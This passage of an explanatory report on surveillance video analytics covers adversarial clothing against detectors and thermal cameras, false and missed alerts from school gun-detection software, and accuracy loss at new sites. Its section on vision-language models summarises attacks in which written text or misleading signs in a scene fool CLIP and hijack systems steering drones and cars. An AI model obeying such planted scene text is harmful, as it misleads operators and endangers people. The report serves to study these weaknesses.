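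In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2020), Jia, Lu and colleagues compared attacks on detection with attacks on tracking, using video filmed from cars. They found that an attack aimed only at the detector had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect tracking. Their own method removed the object's detection box and added a displaced one, which made the tracker predict the wrong position for the object. When the ordinary box returned, the tracker no longer matched it to the old path. This method succeeded nearly 100% of the time by altering three frames on average, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object.

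A tracker protects well against occasional misses but can turn a brief, well-aimed error into a lasting one. The attack by Jia and colleagues is much harder to carry out with clothing because it needs the right error at the right moment. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that recent work has begun to attack multi-object trackers physically and to score the results by identity over time. That measure is more useful for surveillance than the share of frames without a box.

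### Thermal cameras and paired sensors

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off rather than reflected light. The ink on a printed shirt is normally about the same temperature as the cloth around it, so the pattern barely shows. Tests on ordinary cameras therefore provide very little evidence about thermal cameras, which many sites use at night or along a perimeter.

Attackers can design clothing to fool thermal cameras instead. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed such clothing using 3D models of a clothed body. Against YOLOv9, a public detector, it succeeded in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors. The same kind of material in random positions reached only 26.53% and 23.03%, so the design itself added about 54 percentage points in both settings. The researchers also report that, when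 they optimised against several detectors together, the attack transferred well to detectors they had not used. The clothing looks ordinary in visible light, so a guard would have no reason to notice it.

Many night-time systems pair a thermal camera with a visible-light one. How much this helps against an attack depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a printed shirt hides its wearer in 80% of visible-light frames, the thermal detector misses the same person in 5%, and the misses are independent. If a detection from either camera counts, the system misses the person in only 4% of frames (0.80 × 0.05). But an operator who wants fewer false alerts might require both cameras to detect the person. The system then misses the person in 81% of frames (1 − 0.20 × 0.95), slightly more than with the visible-light camera alone. Other systems feed both images into one network, which makes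 the outcome harder to predict.

An attacker can also target both sensors with one garment. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until its wearer activates a hidden pattern, which takes less than a minute. They report success rates above 80% in real surroundings. The hidden pattern also makes routine checks less informative, because detecting the wearer while the pattern is off doesn't show whether the system would detect them with it on.

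### Systems that answer in words

A vision-language model can provide a second check on selected frames, for example to tell whether anyone has climbed a fence. It is a different kind of network from the detector, so a pattern computed to fool the detector may have little effect on it. But if the detector selects the frames, the vision-language model may never receive those showing a person the detector missed.

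These models can also read text in the scene, and it can mislead them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP recognised an apple correctly, but when the researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the apple, it gave "iPod" a score of 99.7%. Captions often repeat words that are visible in a picture, so such a model learns to treat a written word as strong evidence of the thing it names.

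Models that follow written requests can also mistake a sign in the scene for an instruction or for reliable information about an object. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this in *CHAI* (2025) on systems that control drones and cars. The system closest to surveillance searches aerial video for an object described in words. Misleading signs fooled it in up to 95.5% of cases, compared with 81.8% for a driving system and 68.1% for a drone choosing a landing place.

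Those figures don't apply directly to a fixed camera. A slogan on someone 36 pixels tall is illegible, though lettering on a van or a banner may be easy to read. Vision-language models have also improved quickly since these tests. Newer ones may be better at separating a label from the object behind it, but may also read small text that earlier models missed. A film poster, a novelty T-shirt or the name on a delivery van could cause the same kind of error without an attacker, so anyone testing such a product should include plenty of ordinary text.

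### The clothing demonstrations of 2026

Two projects brought adversarial clothing to a wide audience in the summer of 2026. The first was a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, with blurred, flowery shapes in green and pink. According to Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he designed it in response to a trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station. He developed and tested the pattern with YOLO, the family of public detectors that most academic attacks also use.

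Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes trying the shirt in front of a system that drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him on a screen. The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. The effect was real and repeatable on that set-up, but a shirt held up at close range is flatter and more fully visible than one worn by somebody crossing a square. The demonstration also did not involve the Berlin system. Weckert's project text, *Digital Camouflage* (2026), states that nobody outside can verify how a government system would react, and that the manufacturer of the Berlin system is being kept secret.

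Swearingen presented noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he claims his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested, including software used in systems associated with well-known surveillance companies. He did nearly all of this testing digitally.

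His project is more informative than most because he also took part in a test on a commercial product. With the video producer Donut Media, he covered a Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, an American supplier of licence-plate readers. He said afterwards, "We proved it was effective," but the fuller account in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a more limited success. The camera detected the bare car with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered so much more of the car that nobody could sensibly drive it on a public road.

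That was a failure of a commercial system, so the laboratory attacks are not just artefacts of public models. But the test involved one car and one camera, with no published success rate over repeated passes, and the pattern needed far more help than the digital results suggested. It gives little guidance on clothing, since vehicle and person detectors respond to different shapes. A human would also spot the wrapped car very easily in traffic. As TechSpot notes, these patterns do not stop a camera from recording, so someone reviewing the video later can still find the person or car.

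### Privacy, security and the missing evidence

The people who make and buy these garments mostly want to avoid automated tracking, not to commit crimes. Weckert worries that software that flags someone lying on the ground will bring the police to homeless people. In his project text, he also objects that a behaviour scanner has to analyse every passer-by to find the few it is meant to detect. Swearingen felt uneasy about going to a protest where cameras might track the participants, and he describes his patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked". By 4 September, according to rawveg, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to his crowdfunding campaign, which had a goal of $5,000.

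Operators have a serious concern too, because a pattern that hides a protester from a person detector would also hide an intruder at a power station. The pattern could also harm its wearer. If a railway uses video analytics to spot people on the track, a passenger who falls onto it while wearing an effective pattern may get help later, or not at all. Weckert says his shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. Critics cited in Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* think such clothing does more to raise awareness than to change surveillance, which is a fair description of what a shirt can achieve without reliable test results.

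The shortage of evidence affects both sides. Vendors rarely let outsiders test their products, and a private tester who finds a weakness has good reasons not to publish the details. Even if researchers identified the model inside a camera, they still would not know how its tracker, alert rules and human reviewers respond. Research on face recognition has a similar gap, although that is a separate task and a pattern that hides a body may not disguise a face. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises in real-life conditions and concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live systems.

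Schneier worries that people will mistakenly rely on these products. Someone who wears one past a camera gets no sign of whether it worked, and success last month is weak evidence that it still works, because the system may have been updated since.

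## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Even when nobody is trying to fool it, surveillance software reports objects that are not there and misses real ones, the same two errors that attackers try to cause. American schools have had a well-documented case of each with gun detection software from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. The software searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms.

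### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the same alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The Baltimore Banner reported that police drew their guns on Allen. He says they made him kneel and handcuffed him. The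 police found no gun.

The software's mistake and the police response had different causes. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated after several complaints, found that the software had registered a threat because of how Allen moved and held his hand, not because of the bag alone. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. According to *What is Omnilalert* (Matthews, 2026), the object's reflectiveness also contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like one.

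Omnilert has maintained that the system operated as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. Even if the process worked as designed, the software misread the scene, which makes this a technical false positive. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Nobody can assume that 90% of detections with that score are real guns unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes, and guns are so rare in school video that even confident detections can be mostly wrong. The lawsuit also alleges that Omnilert's reviewers, who see alerts before the school does, missed the error and passed the alert on.

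Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software focuses on moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors on dark-skinned people, for example if a camera exposes them poorly. Comparing false alert rates between groups would be a better test.

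After 7:06, the remaining failures were human and procedural. Under the school system's rules, trained safety staff decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only to keep them informed. But the principal could also contact a police officer directly, and did so without knowing the alert had been canceled. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone can easily miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing it only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

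Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because nobody provided attendance logs. The report recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* describes another finding from the report, that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The uncertainty was also lost as the alert was passed on. The software had issued it for review, but 19 minutes later officers were treating it as a person with a weapon.

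### What the lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The complaint describes a larger confrontation than the official timeline does. It alleges that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and that police handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) also reports allegations that the principal took no steps to check whether the alert was still active and that one officer told the students "AI is not the best". Omnilert, the police and the school system declined to comment on the litigation.

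The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, and Omnilert of negligence. Besides damages, they want a court order barring the county and its schools from using gun detection until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. None of those conditions requires a more accurate model. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, makes several recommendations in *Omnilert* that don't require one either. It wants dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers.

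### How many alerts were real?

The complaint, citing the inspector general, alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

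Matthews points out that the other 99% were not all software mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A call to the police also doesn't mean that there was a gun. In November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, a possible gun alert brought officers to Parkville High School in the same county, where they found no threat, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database.

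If the two percentages cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the software's original flags required a call to the police (4% × 1% = 0.04%). Even so, the software may rarely raise a flag on any one camera. The Baltimore Banner reports only that "thousands" of alerts were sent to staff. If there were 5,000 over two years, staff across the county would have received about 7 a day, filtered from about 170 flags a day. The school system says it has more than 7,000 cameras connected, so each camera would produce a flag about every six weeks and an alert to staff about every three years. A vendor could fairly call that a low false alarm rate even though almost none of the alerts staff received were emergencies.

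These figures count only what the software flagged, so they don't measure recall. Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said that officials had shared examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the published statement gives no number. Better numbers could come from a state study of weapon detection in Maryland's 24 school districts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) gives 1 December 2026 as the deadline for the final report and states that the information collected for the study is not a public record, so outsiders may be unable to check the counts behind the study's conclusions.

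### A missed gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and wounded others before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but issued no alert before the shooting began. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the company says the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

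The explanation is plausible. When a person is only 36 pixels tall, a handgun 20 centimetres long spans about four pixels, and the hand hides some of those. Even if the person is 108 pixels tall, the gun spans only about 12. But Omnilert has an obvious interest in offering this explanation, and distance is a poor excuse if the school had reason to believe that the system covered the whole cafeteria.

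A survivor, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose how much its software depends on camera placement, lighting, and the distance and visibility of the weapon. He also alleges that the installer negligently configured and positioned the cameras. These allegations remain unproven.

Changing the alert threshold might not have fixed both problems. If the alleged 90% score is right, a 95% threshold would have prevented the Kenwood alert, but the software would also have missed every real gun that scored below 95%. A lower threshold would have helped at Antioch only if the software had detected the gun with a score too low to trigger an alert, and moving or adding cameras might have helped more.

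Neither case provides an error rate. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its technology, and reporters have no reason to write about the days when it correctly raises no alert. They would also rarely learn of a missed gun that nobody fired. With one missed gun in one shooting, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0 to 97.5%. To be 95% confident that recall is above 90%, a tester would have to present a gun 29 times under conditions typical of the site, and the software would have to detect it every time.

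### The camera as an "unintentional adversary"

Detectors make mistakes even in scenes where almost nothing is happening, not just on hard cases like a crisp packet at an odd angle or a distant handgun. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) studied video in which cars and people barely moved. The true number of objects stayed almost constant, but the number the detectors found kept changing from one frame to the next. A network gives the same answer each time it processes the same frame, so something in the frames had to be changing.

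The team looked for the cause by removing possible explanations one at a time. They placed model people and cars in front of ordinary network cameras, which eliminated motion. They then took frames directly from the camera to avoid video compression, and finally replaced the fluorescent light, which flickers 120 times a second, with a flicker-free one. To measure the instability, they compared the number of real objects detected in frame i, written tp(i), with the number actually there, gt(i):

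F2 = |tp(i) − tp(i+1)| ÷ mean of gt(i) and gt(i+1)

F10 = [highest tp − lowest tp over 10 frames] ÷ mean gt over the same frames

F2 measures the change between neighbouring frames, and F10 the range over ten frames. The largest values for YOLOv5 were:

| Conditions, with nothing moving | Largest F2 | Largest F10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent light | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| No compression, fluorescent light | 13.0% | 17.4% |
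| No compression, flicker-free light | 8.7% | 13.0% |

In a scene with 23 objects, an F2 of 8.7% means the detector gained or lost two objects between one frame and the next. These are the worst cases, so most pairs of frames would have differed less. Other networks were also unstable under the cleanest conditions. The largest F2 was 13.0% for EfficientDet, another object detector, and ranged from 4.3% to 21.7% for three face detectors. It also varied by camera. For YOLOv5 on the same scene, it was 13.1% with an Axis camera and 4.4% with a Pelco.

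Paul and colleagues suspected the camera's automatic adjustment of exposure and gain, which is meant to make video look smooth to people. They could not switch it off, but they could cap the exposure time. The largest F2 was 13.0% with a cap of 1/4 second and 8.7% with a cap of 1/120 second, which leaves the camera fewer possible settings. They concluded that the camera acts as an "unintentional adversary".

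The exposure test supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The team did not know the camera's exposure and gain for each frame, so they could not match lost detections to specific changes in settings. Random sensor noise also differs between frames and may explain some of the fluctuation that remained at the shorter limit. The team used few cameras and scenes, and YOLOv5 is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how unstable current products are.

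A camera's slight adjustments can matter when an object's score is close to the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a car scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next, the detector reports it in the first and misses it in the second. An attacker can calculate changes that defeat even a confident detection, but a camera's adjustments aren't designed to cause errors, so they probably affect mainly objects that were already close to the threshold.

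### What retraining changed

Paul and colleagues then retrained YOLOv5 on about 34,000 consecutive frames from cameras at sites such as a traffic intersection, an airport and a shopping centre. The cameras filmed at different times of day and in rain, fog and sunshine. The team froze almost all of the network and updated only its final detection module. Retraining took less than an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card.

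On the motionless models, the retrained detector found 2.32 more objects per frame on average, an improvement of 14.3%. On a street video from a public dataset, it found about one more object per frame, an improvement of 9.6%. The largest F2 on that video fell from 42.1% to 32.5%, so the retrained detector could still lose or regain almost a third of the objects from one frame to the next.

The widely quoted result of about 40% fewer tracking mistakes comes from that same street video. The tracker assigned a new identity whenever an object disappeared and came back. It used 157 identities with the original detector and 94 with the retrained one, a reduction of 40.1%. The correct number, which the team counted by hand, was 29. If only the surplus identities count as mistakes, they fell by about 49%, from 128 to 65, but the tracker still used more than three times the correct number. A tracker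 that keeps unmatched paths for longer would preserve an object's identity through many of these disappearances, so retraining might help less in a system that has one.

Changing the camera's exposure may be at least as effective as retraining. Paul and colleagues also report 65.7% fewer tracking mistakes from an exposure change alone, though that figure and the 40.1% for retraining do not come from a direct comparison. They also did not retrain a second copy of the detector on an equal number of unrelated still images of people and vehicles, so it is hard to tell how much of retraining's gain came from real video and how much from extra training on people and vehicles.

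Unstable detections can cause false alerts as well as broken tracks. Suppose a harmless object has a 1% chance of being mistaken for a gun in any one frame, independently of the others. Over ten seconds at 30 frames per second, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%. If the alert rule requires three such frames in a row, the chance of a false alert falls to about 0.03%. Real frames are not independent, so a crisp packet that resembles a gun for a whole second would still trigger the alert. The stricter rule would also miss a real gun that the detector picks up only in every other frame.

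## How much accuracy is lost when the camera is new?

The loss ranges from a few percentage points to nearly everything the software could do before, depending on the task and on how closely the training data resemble the new camera's view. Some of the worst results come from anomaly detection, in which software learns what a scene normally looks like and flags whatever differs.

### Anomaly detection in an unfamiliar scene

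Researchers usually train and test anomaly detectors on video from the same scene, and they often report AUCs above 0.85. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) used four public datasets to measure how well detectors work on video from a different scene. UCSD Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways, where the anomalies include bicycles and carts. CUHK Avenue shows a campus, where the anomalies include people running or throwing things, and ShanghaiTech covers several scenes on another campus. Each dataset has a training set of only normal frames and a test set with every frame labeled normal or anomalous.

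The detector has two parts. One is a frozen backbone, a ready-made network that Rashidi did not train any further. It turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar lists. The other part stores the embeddings of the normal training frames and compares each test frame with the five most similar ones:

anomaly score of frame x = 1 − (1/5) · Σᵢ cos(f(x), f(nᵢ)), for i = 1 to 5

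Here f(x) is the frame's embedding, n₁ to n₅ are its five nearest neighbours among the normal frames, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are, where 1 is a perfect match. A frame that closely matches five normal frames scores near 0, and a less similar one scores higher.

Rashidi ran every combination of four backbones, four training sets and four test sets, 64 in all. The average AUCs, with the largest loss first, were:

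| Backbone | Loss | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.235 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| CLIP | 0.211 | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.197 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.175 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| All four, averaged | 0.205 | 0.704 | 0.499 |

The detector did no better than guessing on an unfamiliar dataset. Harder test video can't explain this, because all four test sets count equally in both averages.

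The new scene looks different from the stored one, so every frame gets a higher score. If all the scores rose by the same amount, AUC would not change, because it depends only on their order. But an anomaly such as a bicycle probably alters the embedding of a whole frame only slightly, and a thicker crowd or a change of light can alter it more. ShanghaiTech also mixes several scenes, so frames from whichever scene looks least like the training camera may get the highest scores, whether or not they show anything unusual. Detectors trained on the other datasets averaged an AUC of 0.424 on ShanghaiTech, which means they tended to rank normal frames as more suspicious than anomalous ones.

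The results also depended on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. Training on Ped2 and testing on ShanghaiTech gave an average of 0.384, while the reverse gave 0.589. ShanghaiTech was the best training set overall, perhaps because it is the most varied, but detectors trained on it still averaged only 0.563 on the other datasets.

To check whether the nearest-neighbour score was to blame, Rashidi repeated the test on three of the datasets with a different one, the Mahalanobis distance. It summarises all the normal embeddings by their mean μ and covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together), then measures how far a new frame lies from that cloud:

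D² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The average AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497 with this score and from 0.707 to 0.505 with the nearest-neighbour score, so the problem is not specific to one formula. But both formulas use the same whole-frame embeddings, so the comparison doesn't test detectors that analyse motion or look at each person separately.

DINOv2, the strongest backbone on familiar scenes, lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Rashidi's explanation is that a backbone which captures a scene in finer detail ties the detector more closely to that scene. This may be right, but the figures only weakly support it. All four backbones fell to about chance, so DINOv2 lost the most largely because it started highest. It also achieved the best single result on an unfamiliar dataset, an AUC of 0.714 when trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on Ped2. In these results, a better score on familiar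 scenes did not predict a better score elsewhere.

### What 31,931 false alarms an hour means

Rashidi also set the threshold so that the detector caught 90% of anomalous frames, and reported a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour. At the assumed 10 frames per second, or 36,000 frames an hour, the detector flagged about 89% of normal frames. A detector that flagged 90% of frames at random would also catch 90% of the anomalies and raise 32,400 false alarms an hour.

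At this threshold, the detector was already unusable on familiar datasets, where the median was 26,406 false alarms, or 73% of normal frames. The median on unfamiliar datasets was 32,456, so most of the total was not due to the new camera.

A real system would also merge neighbouring frames into events. In Paris, RATP used a minimum delay of 30 seconds between alerts, which would limit each camera to 120 alerts an hour. That is far fewer than nine alarms a second, but still too many for an operator with dozens of cameras.

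The detector is deliberately simple and works on still frames, so it has no direct way to distinguish running from walking. It reached an AUC of only about 0.62 on Avenue, even after training on that dataset. Its overall average of 0.704 is well below the usual published scores. Rashidi acknowledges that systems trained end to end, or on short clips, might give different results.

An installer could also record some ordinary video from the new camera and store embeddings of that video instead, a step the audit left out. The backbone would need no retraining. If the new video worked as well as the benchmarks' own training frames did, the average AUC would return to about 0.70. Rashidi suggests measuring how much of the loss such adaptation recovers.

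None of these points explains the 0.499, because that figure doesn't depend on the frame rate, the threshold or how alerts are merged. For a detector of this kind, a stored record of what is normal at one site is almost useless at another.

### Pedestrian detectors trained in other cities

A detector that looks for people should transfer better to a new camera, since a person has roughly the same shape everywhere. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two datasets filmed from vehicles. Caltech comes from 10 hours of driving in Los Angeles, and CityPersons from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The paper measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false boxes per image. It counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so it would have excluded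 a 36-pixel figure in a surveillance frame.

On Caltech's test images, a general-purpose detector called Cascade R-CNN missed 6.2% of pedestrians after training on Caltech and 8.8% after training on CityPersons. CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 5.0% and 12.1%. The losses were much larger in the other direction. On CityPersons images, Cascade R-CNN missed 11.2% after training on CityPersons but 36.5% after training on Caltech, and CSP missed 11.0% and 43.7%. Caltech averages about one person in every three images, while CityPersons averages more than six people per image, so training on Caltech gives a detector few examples of crowds.

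Design choices made for one benchmark can add to the loss. The team compared the standard Faster R-CNN detector with a version that other researchers had adapted for pedestrians. When both were trained and tested on Caltech images, the adapted version had a miss rate of 8.7%, against 12.2% for the standard one. When they were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the adapted version did worse, with a miss rate of 21.1% against 17.6%. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), also found that general detectors usually transferred better than specialised ones, but this is not independent confirmation because it tested the same specialised detectors on the same two datasets.

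More varied training data removed much of the loss. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of surveillance and street images, and then fine-tuned it on EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 European cities. The detector missed 9.7% of pedestrians on CityPersons, fewer than the 11.2% it missed after training on CityPersons itself. After training on Wider Pedestrian alone, it missed 16.0%, so training on similar street views still mattered.

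These results are several years old and come from street-level cameras on moving vehicles. They are better evidence of the effect of narrow training data than of the miss rate of a current product on a lamp post.

### Known and unknown sites

ActEV, a series of evaluations by NIST, provides the closest thing to a controlled test on surveillance views. Software has to find activities such as "person enters vehicle" in long recordings. Most of the video comes from the VIRAT and MEVA datasets.

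VIRAT contains 29 hours of video from fixed cameras, mostly on rooftops, overlooking car parks, streets, construction sites and other open areas. *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) describes VIRAT's activities as partly scripted and partly spontaneous but does not give the proportion of each.

MEVA is far larger, and much more of it is acted. Corona and colleagues recorded more than 9,300 hours with 38 ground cameras over about three weeks, and labelled 144 hours for 37 activities. They filmed about 100 actors at the Muscatatuck Urban Training Center, a closed site run by the Indiana National Guard. According to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023), the cameras were off-the-shelf models, often far from the action.

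The team tried to make the acting natural. When they gave each actor a detailed timetable, people concentrated on following it and stopped behaving normally. They had better results giving instructions to groups of five to eight and letting each group's leader assign the roles. They also ran scheduled buses, opened a working café and filmed periods with no direction at all. But access control kept most outsiders away, so even the undirected periods show mainly hired people who knew about the cameras. MEVA has realistic lenses, distances and weather, from snow in March to extreme heat in May, but its footage does not come from a real deployment. Only two of its 37 activities, stealing an object and abandoning a package, are threats.

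NIST tested systems both at this "known facility" and at an "unknown facility" for which developers had no video. The hidden test video from the known facility includes cameras that also appear in the public data, according to Kitware, the company that collected MEVA. *Argus++* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2021 scores for both facilities. All nine teams that appear in both lists did worse at the unknown facility. On average, they missed 48.7% of activities at the known facility and 62.0% at the unknown one, with the threshold set so that false alarms for an activity filled 2% of the time when it was absent.

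A two per cent false-alarm limit allows 72 seconds of false alarms an hour for each activity. Someone watching for all 37 activities could face up to 44 minutes of false alarms in an hour when none of them occurs, if the alarms never overlapped.

Argus++, built by Yu and colleagues, missed the fewest activities at the known facility (34.2%), but its accuracy fell the most at the unknown one, where it missed 54.4%. A team from the University of Central Florida (UCF) did slightly better there, missing 53.7%. The IBM and Purdue system lost the least accuracy, with its miss rate rising from 49.4% to 55.3%. Argus++ led that system by 15 percentage points at the known facility but by only about 1 point at the unknown one.

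The two tests differed in more than the site. NIST's *ActEV CLI 20210416* (2021) specifies visible and infrared video with known activities for the known facility. For the unknown facility, it specifies only visible video, with both known and "surprise" activities. Leaving out infrared may have made the unknown-facility test easier, and adding surprise activities may have made it harder. Teams may also have submitted different versions of their systems to the two tests. The 13-point average loss is therefore a rough estimate of the effect of a new site.

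Later rounds returned to the known facility. The 2022 round used MEVA, and the best team still missed 58% of activities, though at a different false alarm setting. The *TRECVID22* summary (Fiscus, Lee and colleagues, 2022) listed new camera views and new sites as future challenges. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) again used data from the known facility. The only large comparison of known and unknown sites is therefore five years old, and current systems could do considerably better at both.

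*Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide* (2022) trained a system on 35,022 MEVA clips, then trained it again with clips from the paper's own activity collection added. With everything else unchanged, the added clips improved the system's result on NIST's hidden test by 32%.

### From the ground to the air

Drones give an extreme version of the view from a high-mounted camera. In their survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that moving from ordinary photographs to drone images caused a 50% drop in person detection accuracy for Cascade R-CNN and a 30% drop for Faster R-CNN, each on a different drone dataset.

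Person re-identification means finding the same person in another camera's video, usually from clothing and build. A method called Bag of Tricks scored 94.2% on Market1501, a ground-level dataset, and 63.4% on UAV-Human, which a drone filmed from 2 to 8 metres up. Another method, OSNet, fell from 84.9% to 42.1% on a dataset filmed at 20 to 60 metres. Nguyen and colleagues do not state what data the models trained on for each figure, so some of the loss may reflect harder images. The figures also don't measure the loss between two sets of fixed street cameras, where the view would usually change less.

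Face recognition lost the most accuracy. VGGFace scored 99.13% on LFW, a set of ordinary photographs, but 16.78% on drone video of cooperative people and 4.95% when the drone filmed people covertly. The drone test was also harder, because it requires picking the right person out of a group, while the standard LFW test only requires deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Part of the problem arises before recognition, when faces are cropped. Cropping them carefully raised the best early model's accuracy on the covert video from 3.72% to 45.84%.

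### The losses side by side

The table below summarizes the main results. The "same test video" column matters because a score can fall when the new test is harder, not only because the camera is new. Keeping the test the same and changing only the training data rules out this explanation.

| Task | Familiar and new data | Metric | Familiar | New | Same test video? | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
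| Anomaly detection, mean of four backbones | Same dataset; other datasets | AUC, higher is better | 0.704 | 0.499 | Yes | Rashidi, 2026 |
| Pedestrian detection, Cascade R-CNN | Trained on Caltech; on CityPersons | Missed on Caltech | 6.2% | 8.8% | Yes | Hasan and colleagues, 2020 |
| Pedestrian detection, CSP | Trained on Caltech; on CityPersons | Missed on Caltech | 5.0% | 12.1% | Yes | Hasan and colleagues, 2020 |
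| Pedestrian detection, Cascade R-CNN | Trained on CityPersons; on Caltech | Missed on CityPersons | 11.2% | 36.5% | Yes | Hasan and colleagues, 2020 |
| Pedestrian detection, CSP | Trained on CityPersons; on Caltech | Missed on CityPersons | 11.0% | 43.7% | Yes | Hasan and colleagues, 2020 |
| Activity detection, mean of nine teams | Known facility; unknown facility | Missed activities | 48.7% | 62.0% | No | Yu and colleagues, 2021 tests |
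| Re-identification, Bag of Tricks | Market1501; UAV-Human | Accuracy | 94.2% | 63.4% | No | Nguyen and colleagues, 2025 survey |
| Re-identification, OSNet | Market1501; PRAI-1581 | Accuracy | 84.9% | 42.1% | No | Nguyen and colleagues, 2025 survey |
| Face recognition, VGGFace | LFW; covert drone video | Accuracy | 99.13% | 4.95% | No | Nguyen and colleagues, 2025 survey |

The rows use different metrics, so they can't be used to rank the tasks by how well they transfer. The pedestrian rows are the most useful for planning. The same detector lost 2.6 points in one direction and 25.3 in the other, so no fixed deduction can turn a benchmark score into an estimate for a new camera.

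### Which change does the damage?

With a new camera, the viewpoint, lighting, image quality, background and frequency of events usually change at once. A few studies isolate some of these changes.

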